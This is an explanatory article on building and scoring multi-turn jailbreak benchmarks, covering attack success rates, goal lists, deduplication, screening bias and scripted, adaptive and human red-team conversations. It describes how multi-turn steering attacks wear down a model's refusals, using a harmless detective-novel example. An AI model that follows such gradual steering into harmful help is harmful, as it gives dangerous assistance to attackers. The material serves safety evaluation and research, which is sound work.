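# Designing Benchmarks for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Robustness

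## What a multi-turn jailbreak benchmark measures

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to give such help anyway. A multi-turn jailbreak benchmark is a standard test of how well a model resists jailbreak attempts that run over several messages. It consists of a list of harmful requests, a procedure for holding conversations about them, and a way of deciding which conversations succeeded. The result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that were successful, which researchers and companies use to rank models.

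As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a new detective novel and has told it never to reveal the murderer. The chatbot is the target model, and the test's goal is to get the murderer's name from it. The attacker, which may be a person, a fixed script or another language model, first asks where the story is set, and the chatbot answers. The attacker then asks who had quarrelled with the victim and gets four names. Finally, the attacker asks which of the four is in prison by the epilogue, and the chatbot gives one name. Each user message and its reply make up one turn, so this conversation has three. A judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or a language model, compares the last reply with the goal and marks the attack a success. The same chatbot might well have refused if the attacker had asked for the murderer's name directly.

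### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

The attacker in this example steers several turns toward one goal. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing such attacks, explains why this can work. Early messages set up an innocent frame, and the model goes along with it. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model's own earlier replies make a refusal less likely, even if none of them was harmful. Many safety mechanisms, however, are most reliable when the harmful intent is explicit in a single message.

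*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-turn" for attacks that make several separate harmful requests in one conversation, rather than attacks that steer the model toward a single answer over several turns. The attacker tries to jailbreak the model in the first turn, using a method designed for single messages, and then asks further harmful questions. For example, an attacker who had already got the model to name the murderer in a mystery novel would then ask how the murderer got into the locked study, or ask for the ending of a different book.

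The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which requests are counted. If a model complies with 2 of 100 opening requests and then answers every follow-up question in those two conversations, its ASR is 2% on the opening requests and 100% on the follow-up questions. Both figures are correct, and a paper could report either as "multi-turn ASR".

### From single-turn suites to multi-turn benchmarks

Many of these tests take their goals from *HarmBench*, a single-turn benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created it to standardise research on automated attacks, where they counted at least nine evaluation set-ups with too little overlap to show which attack was strongest. *HarmBench* provides a list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 involving an image, and a common pipeline for testing them. An attack method turns each behaviour into test messages, the target model replies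 to each message separately, and a classifier decides whether the reply carries out the behaviour or clearly tries to. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models.

Later studies have reused HarmBench's questions without its format. Yang and colleagues built their follow-up test on 320 of them, and Zhang and colleagues ran steering attacks on a subset of 159. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected its goals from fourteen datasets, including HarmBench. This shared source makes scores look more comparable than they are, since a test on 159 of the goals differs from a test on 320 however the conversations are run.

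Several datasets of ready-made multi-turn conversations have come out since 2024. Song and colleagues compare their own, MultiBreak, with the earlier CoSafe, MHJ, RedQueen and SafeDialBench. The last column of the table gives their count of distinct goals for each dataset.

| Dataset | Year | Turns per conversation | Conversations | Distinct goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 2024 | 3 | 1,400 | 961 |
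| MHJ | 2024 | 2–34 | 537 | 406 |
| RedQueen | 2024 | 1 or 3–5 | 56,000 | 656 |
| SafeDialBench | 2025 | 3–10 | 2,037 | 1,078 |
| MultiBreak | 2026 | 2–6 | 10,389 | 2,665 |

RedQueen is large because it applies each of 40 templates to the same 1,400 requests. The number of conversations in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how varied they are.

By August 2026 there were enough multi-turn attack benchmarks for *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) to test a defence on seven of them. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. Public trackers also report multi-turn results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, covers 54 models under single-turn and multi-turn attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Its chemical test results are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7%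 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

Single-turn testing is still in use. The industry consortium MLCommons listed the restriction to single-turn interactions as a limitation of version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, and the methodology it released in February (MLCommons, 2026) still deals with single-turn attacks. The network-equipment company Cisco has tested models both ways and warns in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that a single-turn ASR is not a proxy for resilience over several turns.

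### Notation

Zhang and colleagues supply a compact way of writing all this down. Let $M$ be the target model, $x$ the goal, $q_t$ the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the reply. Then

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the history, meaning all the pairs $(q_1, r_1), \ldots, (q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$ that came before. The history is empty at the start, and after each turn the new pair $(q_t, r_t)$ joins it to make $H_t$. The part after the bar is what makes the test multi-turn. The model answers a message in the light of everything earlier in the conversation, its own replies included, so the same words can meet a refusal in a fresh conversation and get help at turn five. Anyone who wants to repeat a test therefore needs the whole history and not just the message that finally worked.

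The judge $J$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. It may read only one reply, $J(r_t, x)$, or the whole conversation, $J(H_t, x)$. Some judges give a grade instead, often from 1 to 5, and then somebody has to choose the grade at which success begins. In the simplest case there are $N$ goals, one conversation per goal and one verdict at the end of each conversation, after $T$ turns:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(H_T^{(i)}, x_i).$$

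If the judge marks 53 of 159 goals as reached, the ASR is 33.3%.

Papers count different things in this fraction. Zhang and colleagues count goals, while Mazeika and colleagues count test messages, many of which may test the same behaviour. Song and colleagues count conversations that succeed within $N$ tries (here $N$ is the number of tries, not of goals) and write the result as ASR@$N$. Since MultiBreak has nearly four conversations per goal on average, a goal with many conversations weighs more in its score than a goal with one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find the name "attack success rate" misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but jailbreak studies generally report the share of goals that the attacker reached, and the attacker may have made hundreds of attempts at each.

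### The choices behind a score

A benchmark's score depends on several choices by its designer. The choice of goals determines which kinds of harm are tested and how hard it is to get an answer. The conversation can be scripted, with the user's messages fixed in advance, or adaptive, with the attacker writing each message after reading the model's last reply. The attack budget limits how many turns, retries, restarts and samples the attacker may use on one goal. A judge then marks the model's replies, and an aggregation rule combines the marks from several turns or tries into one verdict. The rule may count a jailbreak as successful if any reply in the conversation is harmful, or it may consider only the final reply.

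The last choice is how to configure the target model. The configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), the temperature (how random the word choice is), the maximum reply length, and whether the model reasons before it answers.

Any of these can change a score substantially. When Zhang and colleagues gave rival attacks the same budget and the same judge, the ranking of the attacks changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the maximum reply length could shift ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of earlier work, which look for set phrases in a reply. On Cisco's multi-turn test, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an ASR of 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, so a table that omits the reasoning setting could be reporting either figure.

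How much of the configuration a tester controls depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People can use a closed model only through its owner's product or programming interface. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that this leaves the owner with ways to detect and disrupt misuse that are unavailable for open-weight models.

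### What the score estimates

Suppose one model has an ASR of 40% on such a test and another has 65%. Whether the second model is less safe depends on what the two percentages represent. Chouldechova and colleagues approach this problem through a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These rates accurately describe the patients in the trial. The researchers also use them to estimate survival rates in the wider population, which they cannot observe. Those population rates are the estimands. Calling the new treatment better requires a further step, because side effects and cost may matter too.

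Now suppose the researchers had measured survival after two years under the new treatment and after three years under the standard one. Patients on the standard treatment would have had an extra year in which to die, so the new treatment could show higher survival without being any better. Enrolling ten thousand more patients would not help, because it would make both estimates more precise without making them measure the same thing.

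An ASR is an estimate in the same sense. Its estimand, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, depends on three ingredients. They are the true criterion of success $s$, the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals that the test is supposed to represent, and the conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover what the attacker knows, may do and may spend. They write it for single prompts. Carried over to a steering conversation that runs under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$, it becomes

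$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(H_T, x) = 1\,],$$

the probability that a conversation about a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ ends in real harmful help. No benchmark has access to $s$ or to the whole of $\mathcal{D}$. It has a judge $J$ in place of the one and a finite list of goals in place of the other.

A comparison of ASRs is meaningful when their estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a valid measurement of its estimand (measurement validity).

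Published comparisons can lack coherence. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for an established rival. For their own attack, they drew 392 replies per goal, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and counted the goal as reached if that reply succeeded. For the rival, they drew one reply per goal, so the two ASRs are no more comparable than two-year and three-year survival rates. If a model gives a harmful reply only once in a hundred draws, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 independent draws is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The gap may therefore reflect the number of draws more than the quality of the attack.

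Multi-turn tests offer more ways to make the same mistake. One model may have faced five turns per goal and another ten, or one score may come from steering and the other from follow-up questions. Readers can catch these differences only if the publisher says how it computed the score. Gray Swan labels its weapons figures as the chance of a break within one attempt, so readers at least know the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define ASR ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. Recomputing the scores afterwards is seldom possible unless the testers kept very detailed logs.

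Validity can fail even when the estimands match. The list may contain requests that no reasonable policy forbids, or the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. Standard settings do not prevent this. In HarmBench, ASR fell as replies got longer, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and built a better classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors caused the drop. Extra words at the end of a harmful reply do not normally make it harmless, so the judge's error rate was probably changing with length. A fixed length stops that error from varying between papers, but the same judge can still misjudge one model's replies more often than another's.

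Defining success precisely and measuring it well is also not enough. In an example from the same paper, an undesirable reply is any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A simple text search would then be a perfect judge, but the resulting ASR would have nothing to do with safety.

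## Choosing the harmful requests

Designers have to build a benchmark's list of goals themselves. They cannot draw goals at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution the goals are supposed to represent, because nobody has a register of all the harmful requests that people might make. Usually they choose hazard categories, collect or write requests for each one, remove near-duplicates, check that an answer would do harm, and balance the categories. Some also drop requests that nearly all models refuse or nearly all models answer.

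### Categories and sources

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) analyses six benchmarks, including SafetyBench, with seven hazard categories, and AIR-Bench 2024, with 314. Fine categories can reveal that a model refuses to help with credit-card fraud but helps with fake invoices. However, they need many goals, and commonly used sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). If a model's true ASR is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points with 500 independent goals and ±10 points with 100. For a category with ten goals, it is about ±31 points, which is too wide for most comparisons.

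Some designers borrow their categories. *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the 6 domains and 66 categories of an earlier benchmark, Salad-Bench. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, starts from 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. With a rulebook, readers can look up the guideline and decide whether an answer would break it.

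Liu and colleagues had five language models write ten questions for each guideline, producing 3,350 candidates. More often, designers reuse older lists, as Yang and colleagues did when they built their follow-up test from HarmBench. This takes less work, but published prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then refuse the exact wording of a test request while answering a reworded version. To avoid this, Zhang, Cao and colleagues have a language model write new messages during each evaluation, and they report that this cuts leakage by more than half. However, the models being compared no longer face the same messages.

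### Near-duplicates

Merged and machine-written lists contain many requests that differ only in wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity of every pair of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. More than 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to another prompt, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. When prompts with a similarity of at least 0.85 were counted as duplicates, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the same threshold, HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%, but its comparison sample from GSM8K had only 3.5%.

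Duplicates give some requests extra weight. Suppose 21 of the 100 goals on a list are rewordings of one request, and a model answers this request but refuses everything else. Its ASR is 21%, but with a single copy it would be 1 in 80, or about 1%. If the model refuses the repeated request but answers some of the others, the copies make it look safer than it is. In both cases the margin of error is too small, because the calculation treats 21 versions of one request as 21 independent observations.

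There are several ways to find duplicates. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains malicious, ambiguous and harmless versions of the same tasks. Within each combination of harm domain and task type, it compares the word sequences in each pair of prompts and drops those with an overlap above 0.7. *Chain of Risk* (2026) merges seven public sources into one dataset and compares prompts by the set of words or word pieces they share. This is meant to keep lightly edited attack templates from giving too much weight to particular sources or jailbreak styles.

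Word overlap misses some duplicates. In the detective-novel example, "Who did it?" and "Name the murderer" have no word in common. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, can catch such pairs. Song and colleagues used them with a similarity threshold of 0.7 to merge the single-turn sources of MultiBreak. This reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to 125, HarmBench from 200 to 155, and LatentJailbreak from 416 to 14. A low threshold can also merge requests that should stay separate, such as one for the murderer's name and one for the victim's. And since 0.7 means something different on each similarity measure, readers can't tell from the number alone how strict the threshold was.

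### Checking that an answer would do harm

A request can sound improper and still have a harmless answer. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 prompts of their own, ten for each of 16 categories from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. When they put each prompt to the models once without a jailbreak, the ASR ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and it reached 0.8 to 0.94 in a few categories, such as adult content. Either the models were giving harmful help even without a jailbreak, or many of the prompts were not harmful.

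Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were not harmful. Some of the adult-content prompts ask for tips on using dating apps for adults or for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering them would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

They then reviewed each of the ten prompts on political activities. OpenAI's policy at the time banned political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly not violations. Most of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something, so it can say yes or ask for details without producing campaign material. Two never mention politics and could be ordinary marketing requests.

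Chu and colleagues also published sample replies from Meta's Llama 3, which refused the only request that was clearly a violation. A judge that counted its other nine replies as successes would still have given it an ASR of 90% in this category. Chu and colleagues concluded that political activities had the highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading.

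The 160 prompts lack content validity, which is the degree to which a test's items represent what it is supposed to measure. A driving theory exam with only questions about car prices would have the same defect, however fairly it was marked. A better judge would not solve the problem, because even a perfect judge would mark every answer to a harmless request as harmless. Attacks using those requests could then never count as successful, and the ASR would be too low instead of too high.

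Some of the verdicts on the political prompts could change in a multi-turn test. Llama 3 responded to both of the clearly harmless prompts by asking for more information, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a second turn might then have led to a real violation. For a multi-turn test, it is safer to write the goal as a finished product, such as a set of campaign emails for a particular group of voters, than as an opening question, because the judge can then tell whether the conversation produced it.

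The simplest check is to have people read the requests. Annotators for *OpenSafeIntent* confirmed the stated intent of all the malicious and harmless prompts they checked, and of 97.8% of the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues first filtered their 3,350 candidates automatically, keeping the 1,935 that at least two of five further models refused. Medical professionals later reviewed the conversations in the test set.

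Screening for refusals suits a multi-turn benchmark, because a question that models answer when asked directly can't test whether a longer conversation steers them into answering. It is a weaker check for harm, because models also refuse some harmless questions, and the rule removes any harmful question that at least four of the five models answered, even though those questions may matter most.

### Balance between categories

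The overall ASR is an average of the category ASRs, weighted by the number of goals or conversations in each. Some designers make the weights equal. Liu and colleagues, for example, drew five conversations for each pairing of the 67 guidelines with seven attack strategies, which gives $67 \times 7 \times 5 = 2{,}345$ conversations. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they make a rare hazard count as much as a common one, and a minor hazard as much as a serious one. Weighting by real use would require data on what people ask, which outside researchers seldom have.

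Balancing the categories does not make their results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues note that designers have no principled way to match difficulty across categories and often do not try. A model may get the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. If its ASR is 70% in one category and 40% in another, the difference may come from the prompts. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts were representative samples of a deployed system's conversations, because it would then show which category users get harmful replies in more often.

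### Screening for difficulty

If every model refuses a request, or every model answers it, the request does not help to rank them. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026), which describes a method for building tests of models that handle images, makes this point and selects items on which models disagree. *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses a simple measure for the same purpose. Let $p$ be the share of models that succeed on an item. Its power to separate models is

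$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when half the models succeed, 0.09 when nine in ten do, and zero when all of them agree.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, goes further and estimates two properties of each item from the results of many models. In a jailbreak test, the probability that model $m$ resists prompt $i$ would be

$$P_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall safety, $b_i$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. This takes a lot of data. For AIR-Bench, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* draws on the results of 82 models on 5,694 prompts.

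There is a strong case for removing goals that every model refuses when the aim is to rank models, because conversations are expensive to run and these goals don't change the ranking. However, removing them raises the ASR. If a model fails on 50 of 1,000 goals, its ASR is 5%. If the designer removes 800 goals that all models refuse, the same 50 failures give an ASR of 25%, which is no longer an estimate of how often the model fails on the original kind of request.

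Designers often select for a high attack success rate (ASR) instead of disagreement between models, and the two can conflict. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran existing attacks on 200 HarmBench goals, using four small open-weight development models. From the resulting pool they selected benchmarks of 500 prompts and tested them on ten other models. They counted a pair of models as separated if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. With single-turn prompts picked at random, the average ASR was 53.1% and the benchmark separated 86.7% of the pairs. Picking the prompts that had succeeded against the most development models raised the ASR to 81.8% but lowered the share of separated pairs to 71.1%, since most prompts now succeeded against most models. With multi-turn attacks, the same selection method raised both the ASR, from 46.0% to 77.5%, and the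 share of separated pairs, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

### How MultiBreak selects its conversations

Song and colleagues chose what to include in MultiBreak mainly by whether it succeeded against models. After the first round of filtering, they had 3,010 intents (their word for goals) and 2,201 ready-made conversations from earlier multi-turn datasets. When they removed duplicates, they kept the copy with the best attack performance.

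They also tried to remove conversations that were not really harmful by running each one against seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and keeping those that succeeded often enough. For example, a conversation from CoSafe or SafeDialBench had to succeed against at least two of the seven. This is a doubtful test of harm, because it removes dangerous requests that every model refuses and can keep harmless ones if the judge is too quick to call replies harmful.

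Language models then wrote scripted conversations of two to six turns for the intents. Song and colleagues tried each conversation on four open-weight models, from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. They discarded it at once if a simple detector found refusals, and otherwise two judges marked the replies: LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Let $a$ be the share of these verdicts that count as successes, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $f$ the similarity in meaning between the conversation and the original intent. The rule is

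$$
\begin{cases}
\text{accept} & \text{if } a \ge 0.75 \text{ and } f \ge 0.5,\\
\text{rewrite} & \text{if } a < 0.75,\ \sigma \ge 0.2 \text{ and } f \ge 0.5,\\
\text{discard} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Four models and two judges give eight verdicts, so a conversation needs six successes for acceptance. For yes-or-no verdicts $\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$, so a single success in eight gives 0.33, which is enough to qualify for rewriting. The rule therefore discarded a conversation that stayed on topic only if it had no successes. Another language model reworded the conversations in the middle group, and those that then reached 0.75 were also accepted. After several rounds, the benchmark had 10,389 conversations.

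These conversations cover 2,665 of the 3,010 intents. Presumably no conversation passed for the other 345, which would make them the intents that the screening models defended against best. Selection also changed the mix of topics. Advice in regulated fields such as medicine, law and finance grew from 8.2% of the intents to 24.8% of the conversations, while fraud fell from 20.2% to 8.7%. Song and colleagues attribute the largest shifts to how hard each category is to jailbreak and how firmly models' safety training suppresses it. These shifts can change a model's score considerably. For example, a model with an ASR of 80% on regulated advice and 40% on everything else would score 43% with the original share of regulated advice and 50% with the final one.

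MultiBreak still covers its 26 categories more evenly than the older datasets do. Song and colleagues measure this with a diversity score,

$$D = \frac{1}{\log 26}\sum_{i=1}^{26} -p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of conversations in category $i$. The score is 1 if all categories are equally large and 0 if everything is in one category. MultiBreak gets 0.942, CoSafe 0.843, MHJ 0.810, SafeDialBench 0.762 and RedQueen 0.680.

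They then ran all five datasets against three open-weight and two closed models. The table gives the ASR over conversations with one try each. In each cell, the first figure is the ASR as judged by LLaMA Guard and the second is the ASR as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 7B (open) | Qwen3 8B (open) | Llama 3.1 8B (open) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | GPT-4.1 mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
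| CoSafe | 12.7% / 23.5% | 7.9% / 34.0% | 6.3% / 45.6% | 5.9% / 55.7% | 1.9% / 55.2% |
| MHJ | 29.3% / 4.8% | 43.7% / 16.8% | 48.8% / 51.2% | 40.1% / 67.8% | 40.2% / 70.1% |
| SafeDialBench | 10.0% / 22.6% | 14.8% / 42.6% | 11.8% / 40.5% | 14.2% / 63.2% | 7.8% / 63.9% |
| RedQueen | 18.5% / 2.9% | 17.8% / 10.9% | 7.0% / 7.9% | 11.9% / 38.3% | 6.2% / 58.2% |
| MultiBreak | 83.3% / 26.6% | 81.1% / 48.0% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 67.7% / 69.6% | 74.8% / 80.4% |

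MultiBreak has the highest attack success rate (ASR) in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On DeepSeek-R1 7B, it leads the next dataset by 54 percentage points with LLaMA Guard as the judge and by 3 with GPT-4o-mini. With ten tries per conversation, its ASR on every model is at least 88% with LLaMA Guard and about 78% or more with GPT-4o-mini.

All five targets are small or low-cost models from 2024 and 2025, but conversations that beat a small model can also work on a stronger one. In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues built 880 conversations by screening against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and tried them on the larger, closed GPT-5. With LLaMA Guard as the judge, the ASR was 36.5% on the screening model and 32.4% on GPT-5. None of the older datasets exceeded 8.7% on GPT-5.

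A high ASR shows that the conversations are effective attacks, but not that MultiBreak measures safety better than CoSafe does. According to LLaMA Guard, the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, had an ASR of 10.8% on the conversations that Song and colleagues started with and 68.2% on the finished benchmark, because the new conversations were stronger and the weaker ones had been excluded.

### The bias from keeping what beats certain models

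Screening affects comparisons most when one of the models being compared was also used to screen the prompts. Suppose models A and B each give harmful replies to 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent. Out of 1,000 prompts, each model fails on 100, and both fail on the same 10. If a designer keeps only the 100 prompts on which A failed, A has an ASR of 100% on the resulting benchmark, or somewhat less if its replies vary from run to run. B fails on 10 of those prompts, so its ASR is 10% and it looks ten times as safe as A, even though both models failed equally often on the original prompts.

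After this kind of screening, B's expected score is

$$P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails}) = \frac{P(\text{both fail})}{P(\text{A fails})}.$$

B's score depends on how much its failures overlap with A's. If B were closely related to A and failed on exactly the same prompts, it would also score 100%, whereas it would score zero if it failed only on other prompts.

Screening against both models treats A and B alike but makes comparisons with other models unfair. In the same example, 190 prompts succeed against at least one of the two, and A and B each have an ASR of 53% on those prompts. A third model that is just as weak overall, but has different weak spots, has an ASR of about 10% on the same prompts.

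Researchers found this bias before jailbreak benchmarks existed. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model from four tests of language understanding, and repeated this with 18 models. The remaining questions were harder for nearly all models, but the ranking changed with the choice of filtering model. A model typically fell several places on the version it had been used to filter, and none rose. Filtering also disproportionately kept questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. The counterpart in a jailbreak benchmark would be borderline requests like those in the political category.

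The evidence from jailbreak prompts is more reassuring. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt their single-turn benchmark without the two Llama models among their four development models. The ASR fell from 93.8% to 93.6% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and from 7.0% to 5.6% for a Llama 3 model with added defences. Leaving out the Gemma model had similarly small effects on its relatives. This suggests that prompts which beat several models exploit weaknesses most models share. The evidence is limited, though, because three of the four relatives had ASRs of about 90% or more, which left little room for a rise. The experiment also didn't test the case in the example, where the screening model itself is on the leaderboard.

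MultiBreak's open-weight targets are all closely related to the models used for screening. Llama and Qwen models did some of the screening, and DeepSeek-R1 7B is built on a Qwen model. This could make open-weight models look less robust than closed ones. It does not seem to have determined how the models rank in the published results, since GPT-4.1 mini has a higher attack success rate than Llama 3.1 8B under both judges.

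Selection can also favour conversations whose replies the judges wrongly mark as harmful. A conversation gets into MultiBreak if LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o-mini mark enough of its replies as harmful, correctly or not, and the same two judges produced the main results. LLaMA Guard marked as harmful 60% of the DeepSeek-R1 7B replies that humans had judged harmless. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two newer judges that were not used in the selection. MultiBreak still led on most models, but on Llama 3.1 8B its ASRs were 58.6% and 48.8%, below the 60.4% and 53.7% of the best older dataset.

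### Held-out screening models and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to screen with models that will never appear in the ranking. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring the difficulty of a filtered test with the models that filtered it, and Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues kept their four development models separate from the ten they compared. The same caution applies to close relatives of the screening models. Screening with several unrelated model families also helps, because no single model's peculiarities then decide which requests stay. Phang and colleagues expect this to reduce the unfairness but not the surplus of contentious items, which they found with every filtering model. Those items need a human check after the screening. By the same reasoning, the judge should be one that took no part in the screening.

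Designers can also test how much the ranking depends on their choices. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark in five ways, for example by doubling its size or leaving out one model family, and compared the resulting rankings of the ten models with the original. The average rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The lowest, 0.82, came from a version that shared no prompts with the original. A benchmark can produce the same wrong ranking every time, so stability alone is not enough. *SSP-Bench* treats validity, discrimination and stability as separate requirements, none of which can make up for the lack of another.

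None of this restores the level of the score, so designers can also set aside a random sample of the candidates before screening and report the ASR on it next to the ASR on the screened set. In the example with A and B, both models would have an ASR of about 10% on a sample of 200 unscreened prompts, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and the apparent gap between them would disappear.

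## Running the conversation and limiting the attacker's tries

Once designers have a list of goals, they have to decide who writes the user's messages and how many chances the attacker gets. The messages can come from a script, a program that reads the model's replies, or a person.

### Scripted conversations

Scripted conversations, such as those in MultiBreak, take few resources to run because they need no attacker during the test. Another laboratory can also send the same messages to a new model a year later. Every model gets the same words, which seems to treat them equally.

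However, the models do not end up in the same conversation. In the detective-novel example, the attacker's third message asks which of the four suspects is in prison by the epilogue, which makes sense only if the chatbot has just listed four suspects. If it refused to list any, a real attacker would change approach, but a script would still ask about the missing list. The chatbot then passes the test partly because the question made no sense. Scripts therefore tend to underestimate what a persistent person could achieve, especially against models whose replies differ from those the script's writers expected.

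### Adaptive conversations

The attacker in an adaptive conversation is usually another language model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks that plan all their messages in advance from attacks that write each one during the conversation, but all five attacks they compare, including the three that plan ahead, can reword a message after a poor reply.

Adaptive tests are more realistic than scripts but more expensive, because every turn needs a call to the attacker model and often another to a judge, whose verdict determines whether the attack continues. They are also harder to repeat, because the attacker's wording varies from run to run. If the attacker is a closed model, its owner can change or withdraw it. To treat targets equally, an adaptive test gives each one the same attacker and rules, though the messages differ. A low score can then mean that the target is robust or that this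 attacker is ineffective against it, and a benchmark with only one attacker cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Human-led conversations

People are the most realistic attackers and the most expensive. In 2024 most automated attacks used a single message, so Li, Han and colleagues commissioned experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). The red teamers used a chat interface to pursue 240 HarmBench goals against four defended versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The first had up to 30 minutes per goal. If that attempt succeeded only in part, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third tried. GPT-4o made the final check.

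On three of the defences, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, they succeeded on 70.4% of the goals, although its original paper had reported 0% for automated attacks. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than a rival defence, RR, but the red teamers reversed that ranking by succeeding more often against CYGNET.

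These results do not isolate the effect of having several turns, because the red teamers also differed from the automated attacks in being human and in having up to three half-hour attempts. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of rates. About 92% of the successful conversations had more than one turn. That figure reflects how people chose to attack with no turn limit, and some might have succeeded with one message. Li and colleagues suggest limiting red teamers to a single turn in a future study.

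Human tests are hard to scale. With 240 goals, three people per goal and 30 minutes each, attacking a single model could take up to 360 hours, not including review. It is also hard to test models equally, because red teamers learn. Someone who has attacked three models may do better on the fourth, so a fair test would vary the order in which people attack them.

Li and colleagues published their successful conversations as the MHJ dataset, which has 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations. When other researchers replay these messages against a new model, as Song and colleagues did, the conversations become scripts in which the red teamers respond to replies the new model may never give. The dataset also has the selection bias of any test built only from conversations that succeeded against particular models.

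### One request in two formats

A more direct way to measure the effect of multiple turns is to keep the request the same and change only the format. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote disguised harmful requests that could be sent as one long message or a series of shorter ones. They tried both formats on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, labelled the replies by hand and excluded the ambiguous ones. The single message succeeded 21.0% of the time and the series 24.1%. Among attacks the model understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

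The two formats often succeeded on different requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a series and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none worked only as a series. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a model that resists one format may not resist the other.

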